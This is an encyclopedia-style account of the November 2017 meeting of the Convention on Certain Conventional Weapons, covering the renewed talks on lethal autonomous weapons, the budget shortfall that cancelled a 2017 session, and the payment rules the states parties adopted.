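# The November 2017 annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons: renewing the autonomous weapons talks while dues went unpaid

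## How unpaid dues cancelled half of the 2017 talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, including landmines and blinding lasers. At their annual meeting in Geneva on 22–24 November 2017, its member states renewed their talks on autonomous weapons for 2018 and adopted rules for what happens when members do not pay their dues. Earlier that year, unpaid dues had left the convention short of cash, and the autonomous weapons talks had lost five of their ten planned days.

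### The convention and its expert group

Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, call the convention an umbrella treaty because its rules on weapons are in separate protocols, and a state party need not join all of them. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body, landmines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind by war. Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 laser protocol because it banned a weapon before anyone had used it.

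At the end of 2016 the CCW had 123 states parties, which the treaty calls High Contracting Parties. They make decisions at the annual meeting or, about every fifth year, at a larger Review Conference. They work by consensus, so any state party can block a proposal by objecting. Davis and Verbruggen cite the exploitation of this practice as one reason many CCW discussions have become deadlocked.

In November 2013 the states parties agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems, a term for which they have no agreed definition but which commonly means weapons that select and attack targets without direct human involvement. About 80 countries attended three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016. The meetings made no binding decisions, and their chairs reported on them under their own responsibility. But the third, chaired by Michael Biontino of Germany in April 2016, ended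 with agreed recommendations for a more formal body, and the Fifth Review Conference acted on them that December.

The new body was the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Under Decision 1 in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), it was to meet for ten days in 2017, chaired by Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, and report to that year's annual meeting. Any state party could take part. The agenda included a working definition, the application of the laws of war, accountability, and the risk of an arms race. The group could only make recommendations, but the change of format still raised hopes because earlier CCW expert groups had led to the negotiation of draft protocols.

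Russia openly opposed creating the group but did not block consensus, according to *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017), a press release from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. France, Britain and the United States supported the group with modest aims, such as sharing best practices and being more open about their legal reviews of new weapons. Acheson (2016), in *CCW Report, Vol. 4, No. 6*, quoted the campaign's verdict that the group was the "bare minimum required to demonstrate credible progress".

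The conference fixed the second of the group's two week-long sessions for 13–17 November 2017 and chose two possible dates for the first. The first session would run on 24–28 April if "all of the financial and budgetary conditions" were in place by 1 March, and otherwise on 21–25 August. The April and August dates were therefore alternatives for a single session, though some accounts (Davis and Verbruggen's in one passage) mention meetings planned for both months as though the group had lost two.

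### Why a meeting needs cash in advance

The 1 March condition came after unpaid contributions had threatened the Review Conference, over which Pakistan presided. The record of the United Nations' *First Committee 17th meeting* (2017) shows that Pakistan's Farukh Amil later told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the conference had been "at serious risk of being postponed" and that holding it had required drastic cost-cutting.

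A few unpaid bills could cancel talks because the CCW is not a United Nations body. It uses United Nations facilities and administrative support, and its states parties reimburse the cost. BWPP's *The BWC Financial Situation and the Start of Private Meetings* (2017) describes the same arrangement for the Biological Weapons Convention. Neither treaty's text contains detailed financial provisions. The CCW's states parties approve a cost estimate for the coming year's meetings, and the United Nations then divides the sum among them and sends invoices.

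Each state's share, called its assessed contribution, follows the scale that the United Nations uses to divide its own costs, adjusted for the difference in membership. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on the November annual meeting adds that non-members who attend must also pay. The money covers expenses such as interpretation and translation, and the salaries of the two people who then made up the Implementation Support Unit, the convention's secretariat.

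A contribution still unpaid at the end of its year becomes part of a state's arrears. For a long time arrears did little visible harm. In *Financing the Implementation of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Use*, a United Nations presentation on the treaty against anti-personnel mines, Kolarov listed unpaid balances going back to 2001 and noted that other states' overpayments had often masked them. In effect, states that paid on time were lending to those that paid late, though nobody had decided that they should. In early 2017, for example, the Biological Weapons Convention held $322,767 in overpayments from 26 countries, most of it from the United States. In principle, the United Nations should have refunded that money.

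The United Nations then began enforcing its rules on funding meetings in advance. *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017), an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, quotes at length from the Implementation Support Unit's account of the change in its report on 2016. The unit wrote that United Nations rules had always required the money for a meeting to arrive before anyone spent it. The organisation now enforced this through international public-sector accounting standards and Umoja, the financial and administrative software it rolled out in November 2015. The secretariat could no longer convene a meeting or renew a staff contract unless it had the cash in hand and "previous arrears are paid in full".

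The Trench describes how the Umoja software can hold up a meeting. Every expense, however small, must have its own budget line. If a line holds too little, Umoja does not release the money, and the meeting stalls because the steps in organising it all depend on one another. Staff cannot easily move funds between lines, even for a few weeks, so a secretariat may have enough for interpreters in November and still be unable to pay its own employees in May.

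An organisation with savings could cover such a gap. The body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons had a working capital fund for this purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such fund, and it could not draw on the United Nations' central reserves because it was outside the core of the organisation. The CCW was in the same position.

Timing made the problem worse, and April was always an optimistic date for the meeting. At the Review Conference, the states parties acknowledged that funds now had to be available 90 days before a meeting, which meant 24 January for a meeting on 24 April. They promised to pay as soon as their invoices came, but BWPP reported that invoices for the Biological Weapons Convention went out only close to the start of the year. If the CCW's invoices followed a similar schedule, governments had a few weeks to process their payments, and even the more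 lenient deadline of 1 March left them about two months.

### From the March deadline to Brazil's payment in September

On 1 March Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who was to chair the 2017 annual meeting, wrote to the states parties to ask for their arrears and their contributions for the year. He warned that the secretariat was at risk because the available money would extend its two staff members' contracts only until the end of April. The group did not meet in April, so its first session moved to August.

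By then the United Nations was circulating tables of what each state owed. The Trench's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament (2)* took its figures from the table of 31 March, which covered the CCW and the conventions on biological weapons, cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. States owed the four treaties a total of $929,112, of which Brazil owed $652,657, or 70 percent. Brazil owed $298,459 of that to the Biological Weapons Convention, so it owed the CCW at most about $354,000.

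Two months later the campaign, citing the United Nations' summary, said Brazil owed 86 percent of the debt to the four treaties. It added that Brazil had last paid its CCW contributions in 2010. Brazil's share may have risen because other countries responded to the warnings and paid. If Brazil still owed the same amount as in March, the total debt would have been about $759,000, and the other debtors would have paid off well over half of what they owed.

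Rowland abandoned the August session on 30 May, a week after the 90-day mark for a 21 August start had passed. A United Nations timetable, *CCW* (2017), lists a two-hour meeting in Geneva on the convention's finances that afternoon. *Money Woes Curtail ‘Killer Robot’ Talks* (Schmitt, 2017) reports a letter of 6 June in which Rowland confirmed that the year's talks would be half as long as planned and that the November session would go ahead only if there was enough money.

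Two expert meetings outside the autonomous weapons group were also cancelled. One was for the parties to Amended Protocol II, the strengthened rules on mines and booby traps, and the other was for the parties to Protocol V, on explosive remnants of war. Each was to last two days, next to the autonomous weapons session in April or August, and prepare for a conference in November.

The campaign called the lost week crucial and urged governments to keep up momentum towards a ban in other ways, by adopting national laws and negotiating a new treaty. Mines Action Canada, one of its founding members, appealed to the Canadian government, arguing that Canada had often acted when the CCW could not. In August more than 100 founders and directors of AI and robotics companies sent the states parties an open letter about the dangers of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2017) told an informal event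 on the subject, held by Germany on 30 August, that the signatories welcomed the creation of the expert group and offered it technical advice. When the group met in November, Human Rights Watch noted that many countries had voiced disappointment at having only one week.

Brazil paid at the end of September. In the spring, a Brazilian foreign ministry official had told a campaigner on Twitter that more payments would come during the year. Brazilian officials had also said in the summer of 2016 that money was on its way to the Biological Weapons Convention, but that debt had not shrunk by February 2017. In October, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that Brazil and other key states had paid, but that the CCW's broader financial problems remained. On 18 October, Amil told the same committee that the November meetings would go ahead as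 planned.

Brazil's money may not have rescued the November talks. It arrived some six weeks after 15 August, the date 90 days before the session. Either other contributions had already covered that week, which is plausible given that the August meetings no longer needed paying for, or the United Nations applied its 90-day rule less strictly than the wording suggests.

### Who was to blame

Most of the public criticism was aimed at the states that had not paid. The campaign named Brazil, and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, blamed structural non-payment by a number of countries. The Trench was harsher, pointing out that Brazil's arrears to the Biological Weapons Convention went back a decade and a half, through strong growth as well as recession, so neither forgetfulness nor a single bad year could explain them. This is hard to dispute, but Brazil's old debt does not explain why CCW meetings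 began to fail in 2017. Brazil had stopped paying the CCW after 2010, and the autonomous weapons meetings still took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016.

The United Nations' new strictness does explain the timing of the cancellation. Davis and Verbruggen give it as much weight as the debts, and The Trench, despite its criticism of Brazil, complained that the Umoja software "imposes bureaucratic rigidity and limits human initiative". In the United Nations' defence, the rule was old, and the CCW was in effect a customer. If the organisation had kept hosting meetings on credit, somebody else would have had to cover the missing dues. Umoja also produced the tables showing who owed money, and The Trench thought that officials were quietly using them to shame governments into paying.

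A third complaint, again from the campaign, was that the states parties should have saved money without cancelling key meetings. The best support for this is the Review Conference, which went ahead after emergency cuts while Brazil was still in arrears. According to the Implementation Support Unit, no meeting could be held until old arrears were paid in full, which would have ruled out that conference. In practice, it seems, a meeting could go ahead if there was enough cash for it, and a cheaper meeting needed less. But the CCW had already made drastic cuts once, a few months earlier, and by March 2017 it was struggling to pay a secretariat of two, which suggests there was little left to cut.

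The evidence suggests that the group failed to meet because of a real shortage of money, not deliberate obstruction. The main debtor was Brazil, which was behind on its dues to several disarmament bodies and came out in favour of a ban that November. The shortage also led to the cancellation of two meetings unrelated to autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots nevertheless hinted at another motive. Its October statement and its review of the year, *2017* (2017), both attributed the failure to meet only "ostensibly" to financial challenges. The suspicion is understandable, since Russia was on record against the group.

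The debts and the rules were therefore joint causes. A shortage of this size should not have stopped the treaty's more than 120 members from meeting. Brazil's whole debt to the CCW was at most a few hundred thousand dollars. A modest reserve would have covered a late payment, and penalties might have brought the money in sooner. The chemical weapons organisation, for example, had multi-year payment plans for debtors and could suspend a member's vote. The CCW's members had never made such arrangements. In July Rowland sent them proposals for repairing the convention's finances, which went to the annual meeting in November.

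## The first expert session and the decision to renew it

The expert group met for the first time on 13–17 November 2017, almost seven months after the earliest date the Review Conference had given it. The annual meeting was due to open the following Wednesday, so delegations had one week to hold their first formal discussion of autonomous weapons and agree on what should happen in 2018.

Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*, and Teicher (2017), in *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, both counted 86 participating countries. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Emanuel Teicher was an adviser to ICT4Peace, a foundation that also took part.

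### A session designed to avoid a fight over definitions

Earlier CCW discussions had often stalled over a working definition of autonomous weapons. Davis and Verbruggen write that Gill steered the group away from that question and tried to build a shared understanding of the underlying issues. He gave much of the week to expert panels and to a three-page discussion paper of his own.

The definition was contentious because it would help decide which weapons any future rules covered. The Netherlands proposed to include any weapon that, without human intervention, selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, once a human has deployed it knowing that nobody can stop the attack after launch. Belgium's definition was much narrower because it also required the weapon to be able to program itself. A missile that compares what its sensors detect with a stored list of target types could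 meet the Dutch definition but not the Belgian one.

States also disagreed about whether to include defensive weapons, partly autonomous weapons and weapons already in service. Brazil said it could not support a definition that exempted all existing technology. Teicher reports that some governments had grown tired of the subject and regarded the insistence on a definition as "a sort of filibuster". China, however, saw real confusion. *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017) recounts that the Chinese delegation suggested some people were talking about unicorns while others talked about zebras and donkeys.

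Members of the first panel, on technology, gave varied forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence would develop, but they agreed that a ban on autonomous weapons would be unlikely to interfere with peaceful uses of AI. Two of them said inspectors could verify a ban much as they verify the ban on chemical weapons, with help from industry. Sean Legassick of the AI company DeepMind said the company supported a ban.

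One expert on the military panel argued that autonomous weapons would reduce civilian harm, but Egypt and Sierra Leone questioned this. Experts and governments broadly agreed that people must keep some form of control over weapons, especially over choosing targets and deciding to attack them. They did not agree on how much control was needed, or at what stage. For example, a commander who approves a type of target in advance has some control, but much less than one who approves each strike.

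In the legal and ethical panel, states agreed only on basic points. Every state accepted that international humanitarian law, the body of rules on conduct in war, applied to autonomous weapons. They did not agree on whether such weapons could ever comply with it, since the law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Most states valued countries' legal reviews of new weapons but disagreed about whether they were enough.

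### The group's conclusions

Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report* (2017) summarises the conclusions the group adopted at the end of the week. The group concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including the potential development and use of autonomous ones, and that states remain responsible for any new weapon they deploy in armed conflict. It also concluded that its work should not hamper civilian research or access to civilian technology.

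The group chose three areas of work for 2018, which Wareham quotes from its report. It would discuss the characteristics of the weapons to reach a common understanding of them, assess how humans and machines interact when states develop, deploy and use the technology, and consider possible ways of dealing with the humanitarian and security problems "without prejudging policy outcomes".

States had to negotiate even these cautious conclusions. China asked the group to delete the paragraph on humanitarian law from the first draft, saying there was no consensus on its wording. Switzerland replied that deleting it would raise doubts about whether the law applied to some weapons, and several other states insisted on keeping it. Brazil and Egypt disliked the word "potential" because some existing weapons might also need attention. Russia wanted to keep the word, and it stayed.

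The word "characteristics" allowed states to keep working on a definition without calling it one. The United States said that states could not yet define autonomous weapons but should develop a common understanding of their characteristics, and Britain agreed to explore those characteristics. Switzerland, New Zealand and others still considered a working definition a necessary starting point. Gill had avoided a deadlock in November, but the group would still have to address the question of scope in 2018.

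The item on policy options resembles a Swiss proposal to mention "possible pathways" for responding to the weapons. Egypt preferred the word "options", which matched the mandate. The group could discuss a treaty under this item without committing anyone to negotiate one.

On the Friday afternoon, most states complained that the draft lacked ambition and urgency. Gill answered that he shared the disappointment from a national perspective, but that it could sharpen the following year's discussion. The group adopted the report by consensus at about seven that evening.

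### What the states wanted

Twenty-two states wanted a ban on autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined the list during the session. According to the Agence France-Presse report *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017), supporters argued that a human must make each individual decision to launch a strike. Panama wanted to act early because developing the weapons would create powerful interests that might later resist control. Uganda warned that without a ban or a moratorium, states would develop and test the weapons, and asked where the tests were most likely to happen.

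The list is only a rough guide to support for a ban within the CCW. At least three of the 22 supporters (Egypt, Ghana and Zimbabwe) were not states parties. Most of the 22 had small military budgets, and only Pakistan had nuclear weapons.

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, called for new international law that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Venezuela, speaking for the movement, said that the expert group should work out the elements of a treaty in 2018 and that states should commit not to develop or use the weapons until a treaty was ready. The campaign concluded from this statement that most states now wanted new law, but that conclusion assumes that every member fully shared the movement's position. Acheson lists thirteen delegations that supported a binding treaty in their own names during the debate on next steps.

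France and Germany thought a ban premature and proposed a political declaration, which would not be legally binding, and a code of conduct. They also suggested a committee of technical experts to follow the weapons' development. Belgium, Spain and Switzerland were among the European states that backed a declaration. Argentina, Brazil and Chile wanted a ban but were willing to accept a declaration as an interim step towards a treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement said a declaration could not replace a treaty, and China supported neither the declaration nor the code.

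The United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed binding measures, including politically binding ones. The Americans and the British said it was "too early" to support a ban. Israel argued that the weapons were futuristic and that opinions on them differed too much to take more than careful, incremental steps. Russia said it was still early and rejected any concrete result, even a provisional one.

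Some states added that existing law and military self-interest already provided protection. Australia, which also considered a ban premature, told the annual meeting that an uncontrolled or unpredictable weapon could have no military use and could not pass a legal review. The Australian Mission in Geneva's *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 22-24 November 2017* (2017) contains the full statement. Japan likewise said that commanders would not want weapons without human involvement, because commanders had to comply with the law and avoid hitting their own side.

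Acheson (2017), in *These are the droids we're looking for*, distrusted these assurances because they came from countries that already had research programmes on autonomous weapons. Acheson thought work could start from a simple description of an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human control. The differences between the Dutch and Belgian definitions suggest that a treaty would have needed more than this description. But the lack of a definition was a weaker reason for refusing a political declaration, which could have stated a commitment to human control and left the details for later.

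### Why all sides could accept the old mandate

The 2016 mandate covered meetings in 2017 only, so the group needed a new decision to continue, and any state party could block it. A mandate to negotiate a treaty could not pass because Russia, the United States and others opposed it, and Russia and China would have opposed a mandate to prepare a political declaration. Supporters of a ban could have blocked a narrower mandate, but that might have ended the talks.

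Repeating the old mandate avoided this problem. It covered a long list of subjects and allowed the group to recommend a response. States that wanted a treaty could keep arguing for one, while their opponents could continue the talks without accepting that negotiations would follow.

Renewing the existing mandate also spared the delegations a new round of bargaining over the agenda. On the Thursday, Pakistan worried that the short list of work areas in the draft report would displace some of the eleven questions on which the original mandate was based. Gill replied that the group was not renegotiating the mandate but "just rolling it over". Cuba and Egypt had also asked for a reference to the earlier list, and Gill pointed out that the draft already included one by citing Decision 1 of the Review Conference.

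In the same discussion, China asked the group to make the length of its 2018 meetings "subject to the financial situation of the CCW". Gill offered to deal with this in a footnote, and the annual meeting's decision included a footnote on finances.

### The annual meeting of 22–24 November

Matthew Rowland opened the annual meeting on 22 November. By Wareham's count, 54 states spoke in the general debate, and nearly all of them mentioned autonomous weapons. Gill then presented the expert group's report. In the discussion that followed, 21 states spoke, including Venezuela on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, and none said it would oppose the proposed mandate. This was unsurprising, since the same governments had approved the recommendation by consensus a few days earlier.

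The meeting also condemned the use of incendiary weapons against civilians and kept the subject on its agenda, but did not agree to strengthen the protocol that restricts them. It asked the next chair to hold an informal consultation on mines other than anti-personnel mines, chiefly those aimed at vehicles. Rowland had revised the agenda after consultations on a proposed item about protecting civilians from conventional weapons, particularly in populated areas. Turkey objected to the item, so delegates could discuss it only under "other matters", and they made no decision on it.

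The states parties adopted their final report at about 8.20 on the Friday evening, after a long debate on finances. The report included the decision to renew the expert group.

### The terms of the renewal

The United Nations' final report on the meeting sets out the renewal in three clauses. In the first, the states parties decided that the group "shall meet for a duration of ten days in 2018 in Geneva". The Review Conference had planned the same number of days for 2017, so the renewal added none to make up for the week lost in August.

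The first clause also required the group to follow Decision 1 and the recommendations that the informal experts' meeting had agreed in 2016, so the full list of subjects carried over into 2018. In the same paragraph, the states parties "welcomed" the expert group's conclusions, which approved the three areas of work but did not replace the older list. The states parties set no deadline for a treaty or a declaration.

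A footnote to this clause reads: "The schedule of meetings shall be decided in light of the financial situation." This wording is narrower than China's proposal because it makes the schedule depend on the finances but keeps the ten days fixed. In practice this offered limited protection, because the CCW could still lose a session for lack of money, as it had in 2017, without anyone deciding to shorten the mandate.

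The second clause applied the Review Conference's rules of procedure to the group, with any necessary changes. The group had to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus, then submit the report to the 2018 annual meeting. A state that disliked a recommendation therefore had two chances to stop it, in the expert group and at the annual meeting. The clause also called for the widest possible participation, in line with the CCW's sponsorship programme, which relies on voluntary contributions to bring a broader range of countries to its meetings.

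Under the third clause, Gill, an Indian ambassador, would continue as chair for a second year "without prejudice to the principle of geographical rotation". This gave the group continuity. CCW posts are supposed to rotate among regions, and the qualification made clear that India's region had not gained a lasting claim to the post.

The final report gives the dates later, in a list of meetings that were all "subject to available resources". If all financial and budgetary conditions were in place by 1 February, the group would hold its first session on 9–13 April 2018 and its second on 27–31 August. If the April session could not go ahead, the group could hold its first session in August and its second on 12–16 November.

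This plan was safer than the one for 2017, which left no later week for the missing session once April and August fell through. The new timetable again had three possible weeks for two sessions, but the August session could now be either the first or the second, with November in reserve. Missing the February deadline would delay the talks but not necessarily shorten them. The deadline was 67 days before the April session, compared with 54 in the 2017 plan, so organisers would have slightly more time after learning whether they had the money. These changes would not help if contributions were still missing in the summer.

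### "A lost year"

Wareham writes that the campaign had sought at least four weeks of meetings in 2018, some in the first half of the year. It also wanted governments to state what result they were working towards. Few states argued for more than two weeks, which Wareham attributes mainly to concerns about finances.

The debate in the expert group broadly fits that explanation. According to Acheson, Britain, Canada and Poland spoke in favour of two weeks, while Switzerland, New Zealand, Latvia and Ireland wanted at least that much. Sierra Leone asked whether two weeks would be enough. But money was probably not the only constraint. States that saw no need for a treaty had little reason to pay for a longer discussion of one, and even four weeks under the same mandate would not have obliged them to negotiate.

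The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2017), which Wareham delivered on 23 November, welcomed the consensus to continue the talks but not "the lack of ambition". The campaign asked the states parties to agree on a negotiating mandate at the end of 2018 and to complete a protocol banning the weapons by the end of 2019. It considered a further search for "options" unambitious because the options were already clear. It also wanted governments to spend more time talking to one another and less time listening to outside experts. Switzerland, Brazil and several other states had made a similar request the week before.

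In its December review of the year, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called 2017 "effectively a 'lost year'" for diplomacy on autonomous weapons, compared with the "tentative advances" of 2014–2016. That is harsh, since the group met for a week, about as long as the informal meetings of earlier years, and the calls for a ban and for new law both gained support. But the group lost the extra week that the Review Conference had planned, and its session ended with a recommendation to try again under the same terms. In his summary of the session, Gill regretted that 18 months had passed without a formal discussion.

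On 17 November, before the campaign published its verdict, Gill answered reporters' questions about the slow progress. He said that "the robots are not taking over the world" and that humans were still in charge, and he warned against "emotionalising or dramatising" the issue. He was "very happy" with the group's start and thought it would be unwise to rush.

His caution made sense because he needed every state's agreement, and an early push for a treaty could have prevented the renewal. But it did not address the campaign's concern that military research was moving faster than the talks. Wareham told Agence France-Presse that armed forces and defence companies were already investing heavily in autonomous weapons. The reassurance that humans were still in charge applied to the situation in 2017, and the campaign wanted rules in place before that changed.

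The campaign briefly got one of its wishes on 22 December, when the officeholders from Latvia, India, France and Iraq announced that the first session of 2018 would move from April to 19–23 February. Three weeks later, after checking the available rooms and money, Gill restored the original April date. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) shows that the group met on 9–13 April and 27–31 August, so it did not need the reserve week in November.

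## The payment rules adopted on 24 November 2017

In the same final report that renewed the expert group, the states parties adopted eighteen financial measures to get states to pay for its meetings. The measures cover how the CCW draws up its budgets, bills its members and responds when money falls short.

### A long argument over money

Work on these measures began at the Review Conference in December 2016. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists speeches on finance by Britain, the Netherlands and Russia in its *Statements from the Fifth CCW Review Conference*. Hans Baritt, the head of financial management at the United Nations Office at Geneva, also spoke. The conference made finance a standing item at annual meetings and asked the next chair to report on possible savings and on ways of working with the United Nations'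 Umoja software.

That job went to Matthew Rowland. According to Davis and Verbruggen, he made his July proposals in a non-paper, an informal document that commits nobody. He presented his formal report to the annual meeting in November, where Baritt and Anja Kaspersen, director of the Geneva branch of the United Nations' disarmament office, briefed delegates on the convention's finances.

France then spoke for a group of twelve states, including large contributors such as Japan, Germany and Britain. A month later, it gave its own view of the problem at a meeting of the anti-personnel mine treaty. France's *Situation financière* (2017) argues that, because of unpaid dues, treaty meetings could be held only through exceptional measures, which slowed the treaties' work and so damaged their credibility.

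The speaker log in the United Nations' *Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW* (2017) shows that finance took up about the first hour of the afternoon of 23 November. Brazil and Venezuela each spoke for just over six minutes, longer than anyone else in that hour, and the United States spoke for less than three. Venezuela had already spoken for five minutes on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement. The log records only names and times, so it does not show whether Brazil was explaining its debts or contesting the proposals.

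Canada, Ireland and Russia also took part in the finance debate but did not speak in that hour, so the discussion probably resumed later. United Nations recordings from the next day support this. Between 5.10 and 6.12 on Friday evening, Venezuela took the floor thirteen times, and Brazil, Cuba and the Netherlands five times each, often for less than a minute. Short, repeated exchanges like these are typical of bargaining over wording. Every state that spoke during that period on Friday, except India, had also joined the finance debate. This fits Wareham's account of a lengthy argument over "financing and other matters" before the report was adopted.

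### Two budgets and earlier invoices

The CCW's financial year is the calendar year. At least ten days before each annual meeting, the secretariat must now send the states parties estimates for an operational budget for the coming year and a preliminary budget for the year after. In November 2017 the states parties accordingly adopted an operational budget for 2018 and a preliminary one for 2019. If they reject an estimate, the secretariat must revise and resubmit it at the same meeting.

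The second budget is meant to get invoices out sooner. A United Nations cost estimate (2011) describes the older practice, in which officials prepared the bills only after the states parties had approved the costs. Under the new rules, the United Nations may calculate contributions from the preliminary budget instead. The United Nations sends a second invoice if the final budget is higher, but the first invoice stands if it is lower.

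Invoices must be sent by 31 December of the previous year or within 30 days after the states parties adopt the budget, whichever is later. For 2018, the deadline was 31 December 2017. There was no preliminary budget for 2018, so the shortcut could not help until 2019.

Each invoice must show a state's new contribution, its old debts and any credit from earlier overpayments. The credit goes first towards the old debts, and the state may deduct whatever remains before it pays. This is fairer to states that pay on time, but a government that can see its credit is more likely to use it, which leaves less spare money to cover other countries' arrears.

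Other measures aim to hold spending down. Meetings should be almost paperless, with only decisions and draft reports printed. If the chair thinks a proposal would be expensive, they must ask the secretariat to report on its cost before the meeting decides. If spending looks likely to exceed the budget during the year, the chair must first consider savings, and the convention may spend the extra money only if it has the cash.

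### How each state's share works out

A state party must contribute to every meeting that its treaty membership entitles it to attend, whether or not it sends anyone. All states parties pay for the annual meeting, for example, but only the parties to Protocol V pay for that protocol's conference. The calculation starts from the percentage of the United Nations' own costs that each state bears:

*Contribution = cost of the meeting × the state's United Nations percentage ÷ the sum of the percentages of all the states billed*

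The division is necessary because some members of the United Nations have not joined the CCW, so without it the bills would add up to less than the cost. The rules also set a minimum contribution of $100, to help cover the expense of collecting it. Tiny bills had been a nuisance under the related Biological Weapons Convention. The Trench found in early 2017 that 51 states owed less than $100 each under that treaty.

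The United Nations (2022) estimated that a two-day expert meeting on Amended Protocol II in 2023 would cost $33,400. Suppose that this is the only meeting on the bill and that the protocol's parties together bear 80 percent of the United Nations' costs. (The percentages in this example are invented.) A country with a 4 percent share would owe $33,400 × 4 ÷ 80, or $1,670. A very small country with a 0.01 percent share would owe about $4, so the United Nations would bill it for $100.

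States that have not joined the treaty pay afterwards, and only for the meetings they attend. If a state with a share of 0.8 percent attended the meeting in the example, the sum of the percentages would rise to 80.8. That state would owe about $331, and the corrected contribution of the 4 percent country would fall to about $1,653. The 4 percent country would receive the $17 difference as a credit two years later, because the United Nations has a year to close its accounts and applies corrections to the following year's bills.

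### Publicity and help for debtors

The United Nations already produced monthly tables of what each state had paid. The new rules require it to publish these tables on the convention's website and require the chair to draw attention to them at organisational meetings. Every annual meeting must also discuss the state of contributions and the financial outlook.

Some evidence suggests that publicity gets small debtors to pay. The Trench compared the biological weapons treaty's tables from October 2016 and February 2017 and concluded that many countries, though not Brazil, had paid promptly after the first one appeared. But publicity was not enough to secure that treaty's meetings. In 2018 its website carried monthly payment reports, yet BWPP warned that arrears still endangered the meeting planned for December.

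If a state's arrears equal or exceed its contributions for the previous two full years, the CCW's new rules encourage it to work out a solution with the United Nations' financial staff in Geneva and to inform the chair. The states parties borrowed this threshold from Article 19 of the United Nations Charter but left out the penalty, which is normally the loss of a member's vote in the General Assembly.

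### The 90-day rule

The most important measure for the autonomous weapons talks is a funding deadline. A meeting can go ahead on the planned date and as budgeted only if the account holds the meeting's full operational budget at least 90 days beforehand. The Review Conference had already acknowledged a 90-day requirement.

The new rules changed the procedure after a missed deadline. In May 2017 Rowland had cancelled the August session. Now the chair may first propose making a meeting cheaper by shortening it, holding informal sessions or reducing interpretation. The chair must consult the states parties and obtain their approval, and may use these cuts only exceptionally, to avoid a postponement or cancellation.

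Such savings had been possible before, and drastic cuts had saved the Review Conference from cancellation. But writing them down gave future chairs an accepted alternative to cancellation and a reason to raise it early. The measure's weak point is the approval requirement, because there is no procedure for obtaining approval between annual meetings. Under the CCW's consensus practice, a single state could presumably refuse, even if its own debt had caused the shortage.

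Shortening a meeting may also save very little. For the expert meeting in the example above, the United Nations estimated that a day and a half would cost $33,100, $300 less than two days. If the 4 percent country failed to pay its $1,670, dropping the last afternoon would cover less than a fifth of the gap. Cutting more time may help more in the autonomous weapons group, since the United Nations (2025) gives separate cost estimates for its 2026 meetings by number of days.

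In December 2018, the biological weapons treaty's members had to hold a plenary informally because no interpreters were available. BWPP reported that the more intimate room made the discussion livelier, but that the lack of interpretation put some delegates at a disadvantage and ran against efforts to promote the use of several languages. That disadvantage would matter far more in negotiating the text of a weapons treaty than in an exchange of views.

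### February or April?

The 90-day rule first caused difficulty within a month, when the officeholders briefly planned to move the expert group's first session of 2018 from April to 19–23 February. Those dates could not satisfy the rule, because the deadline for a session on 19 February was 21 November, the day before the annual meeting opened. The states parties had not yet adopted the rule or a budget for 2018.

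The table applies the rule to the February proposal and to three meetings on the official 2018 calendar. The last column shows how long states would have had to pay if the United Nations had sent their invoices on the last permitted day, 31 December 2017.

| Start of meeting in 2018 | Full budget due | Time to pay after the last invoice date |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February, autonomous weapons (proposed) | 21 November 2017 | None: due 40 days earlier |
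| 9 April, autonomous weapons | 9 January | 9 days |
| 11 June, experts on Amended Protocol II | 13 March | 72 days |
| 27 August, autonomous weapons | 29 May | 149 days |

According to Wareham, Gill restored the April dates on 11 January 2018, two days after the 90-day deadline for that session. He had checked the finances as well as room availability, so money was part of the decision, but that does not show the 90-day rule was the reason. A shortage of rooms in February could also have led him to restore the April dates.

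Even the April session could have met the general rule's deadline only if the invoices had gone out well before the end of December or the account had already held enough money, because few finance ministries could have paid a new invoice in nine days over the New Year holiday. The separate 1 February deadline for the April session in effect allowed for this by giving states 23 more days.

The final report thus contained a strict rule and a looser one for the same session. The looser rule was sensible, but it shows how hard it was to combine a 90-day deadline with a meeting early in the year. The lasting remedy was to send invoices based on the preliminary budget, which could give states months rather than days to pay, though they would still have to act on the invoices.

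### No penalty and no reserve

None of the eighteen measures penalizes a state for not paying. Late contributions accrue no interest, and a state in arrears loses no rights, however old the debt. A state that ignores its invoices is listed in a monthly table and offered help. Unpaid contributions can shorten a meeting for all states, including those that have paid.

The chemical weapons organisation could suspend a member's vote, but despite that threat Brazil had fallen behind on its dues there too. The organisation also had less formal ways of applying pressure. In 2016, according to The Trench, there was growing talk that its secretariat would stop considering Brazilians for jobs until Brazil had paid.

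Copying that sanction would also have been difficult in the CCW. Its members decide by consensus and rarely vote, so an effective penalty would have to remove a debtor's power to block decisions. That power is the main protection the CCW offers a country worried about limits on its weapons. Any state could have blocked such a penalty in November 2017, which may help explain why the measures encourage debtors to pay rather than threaten them.

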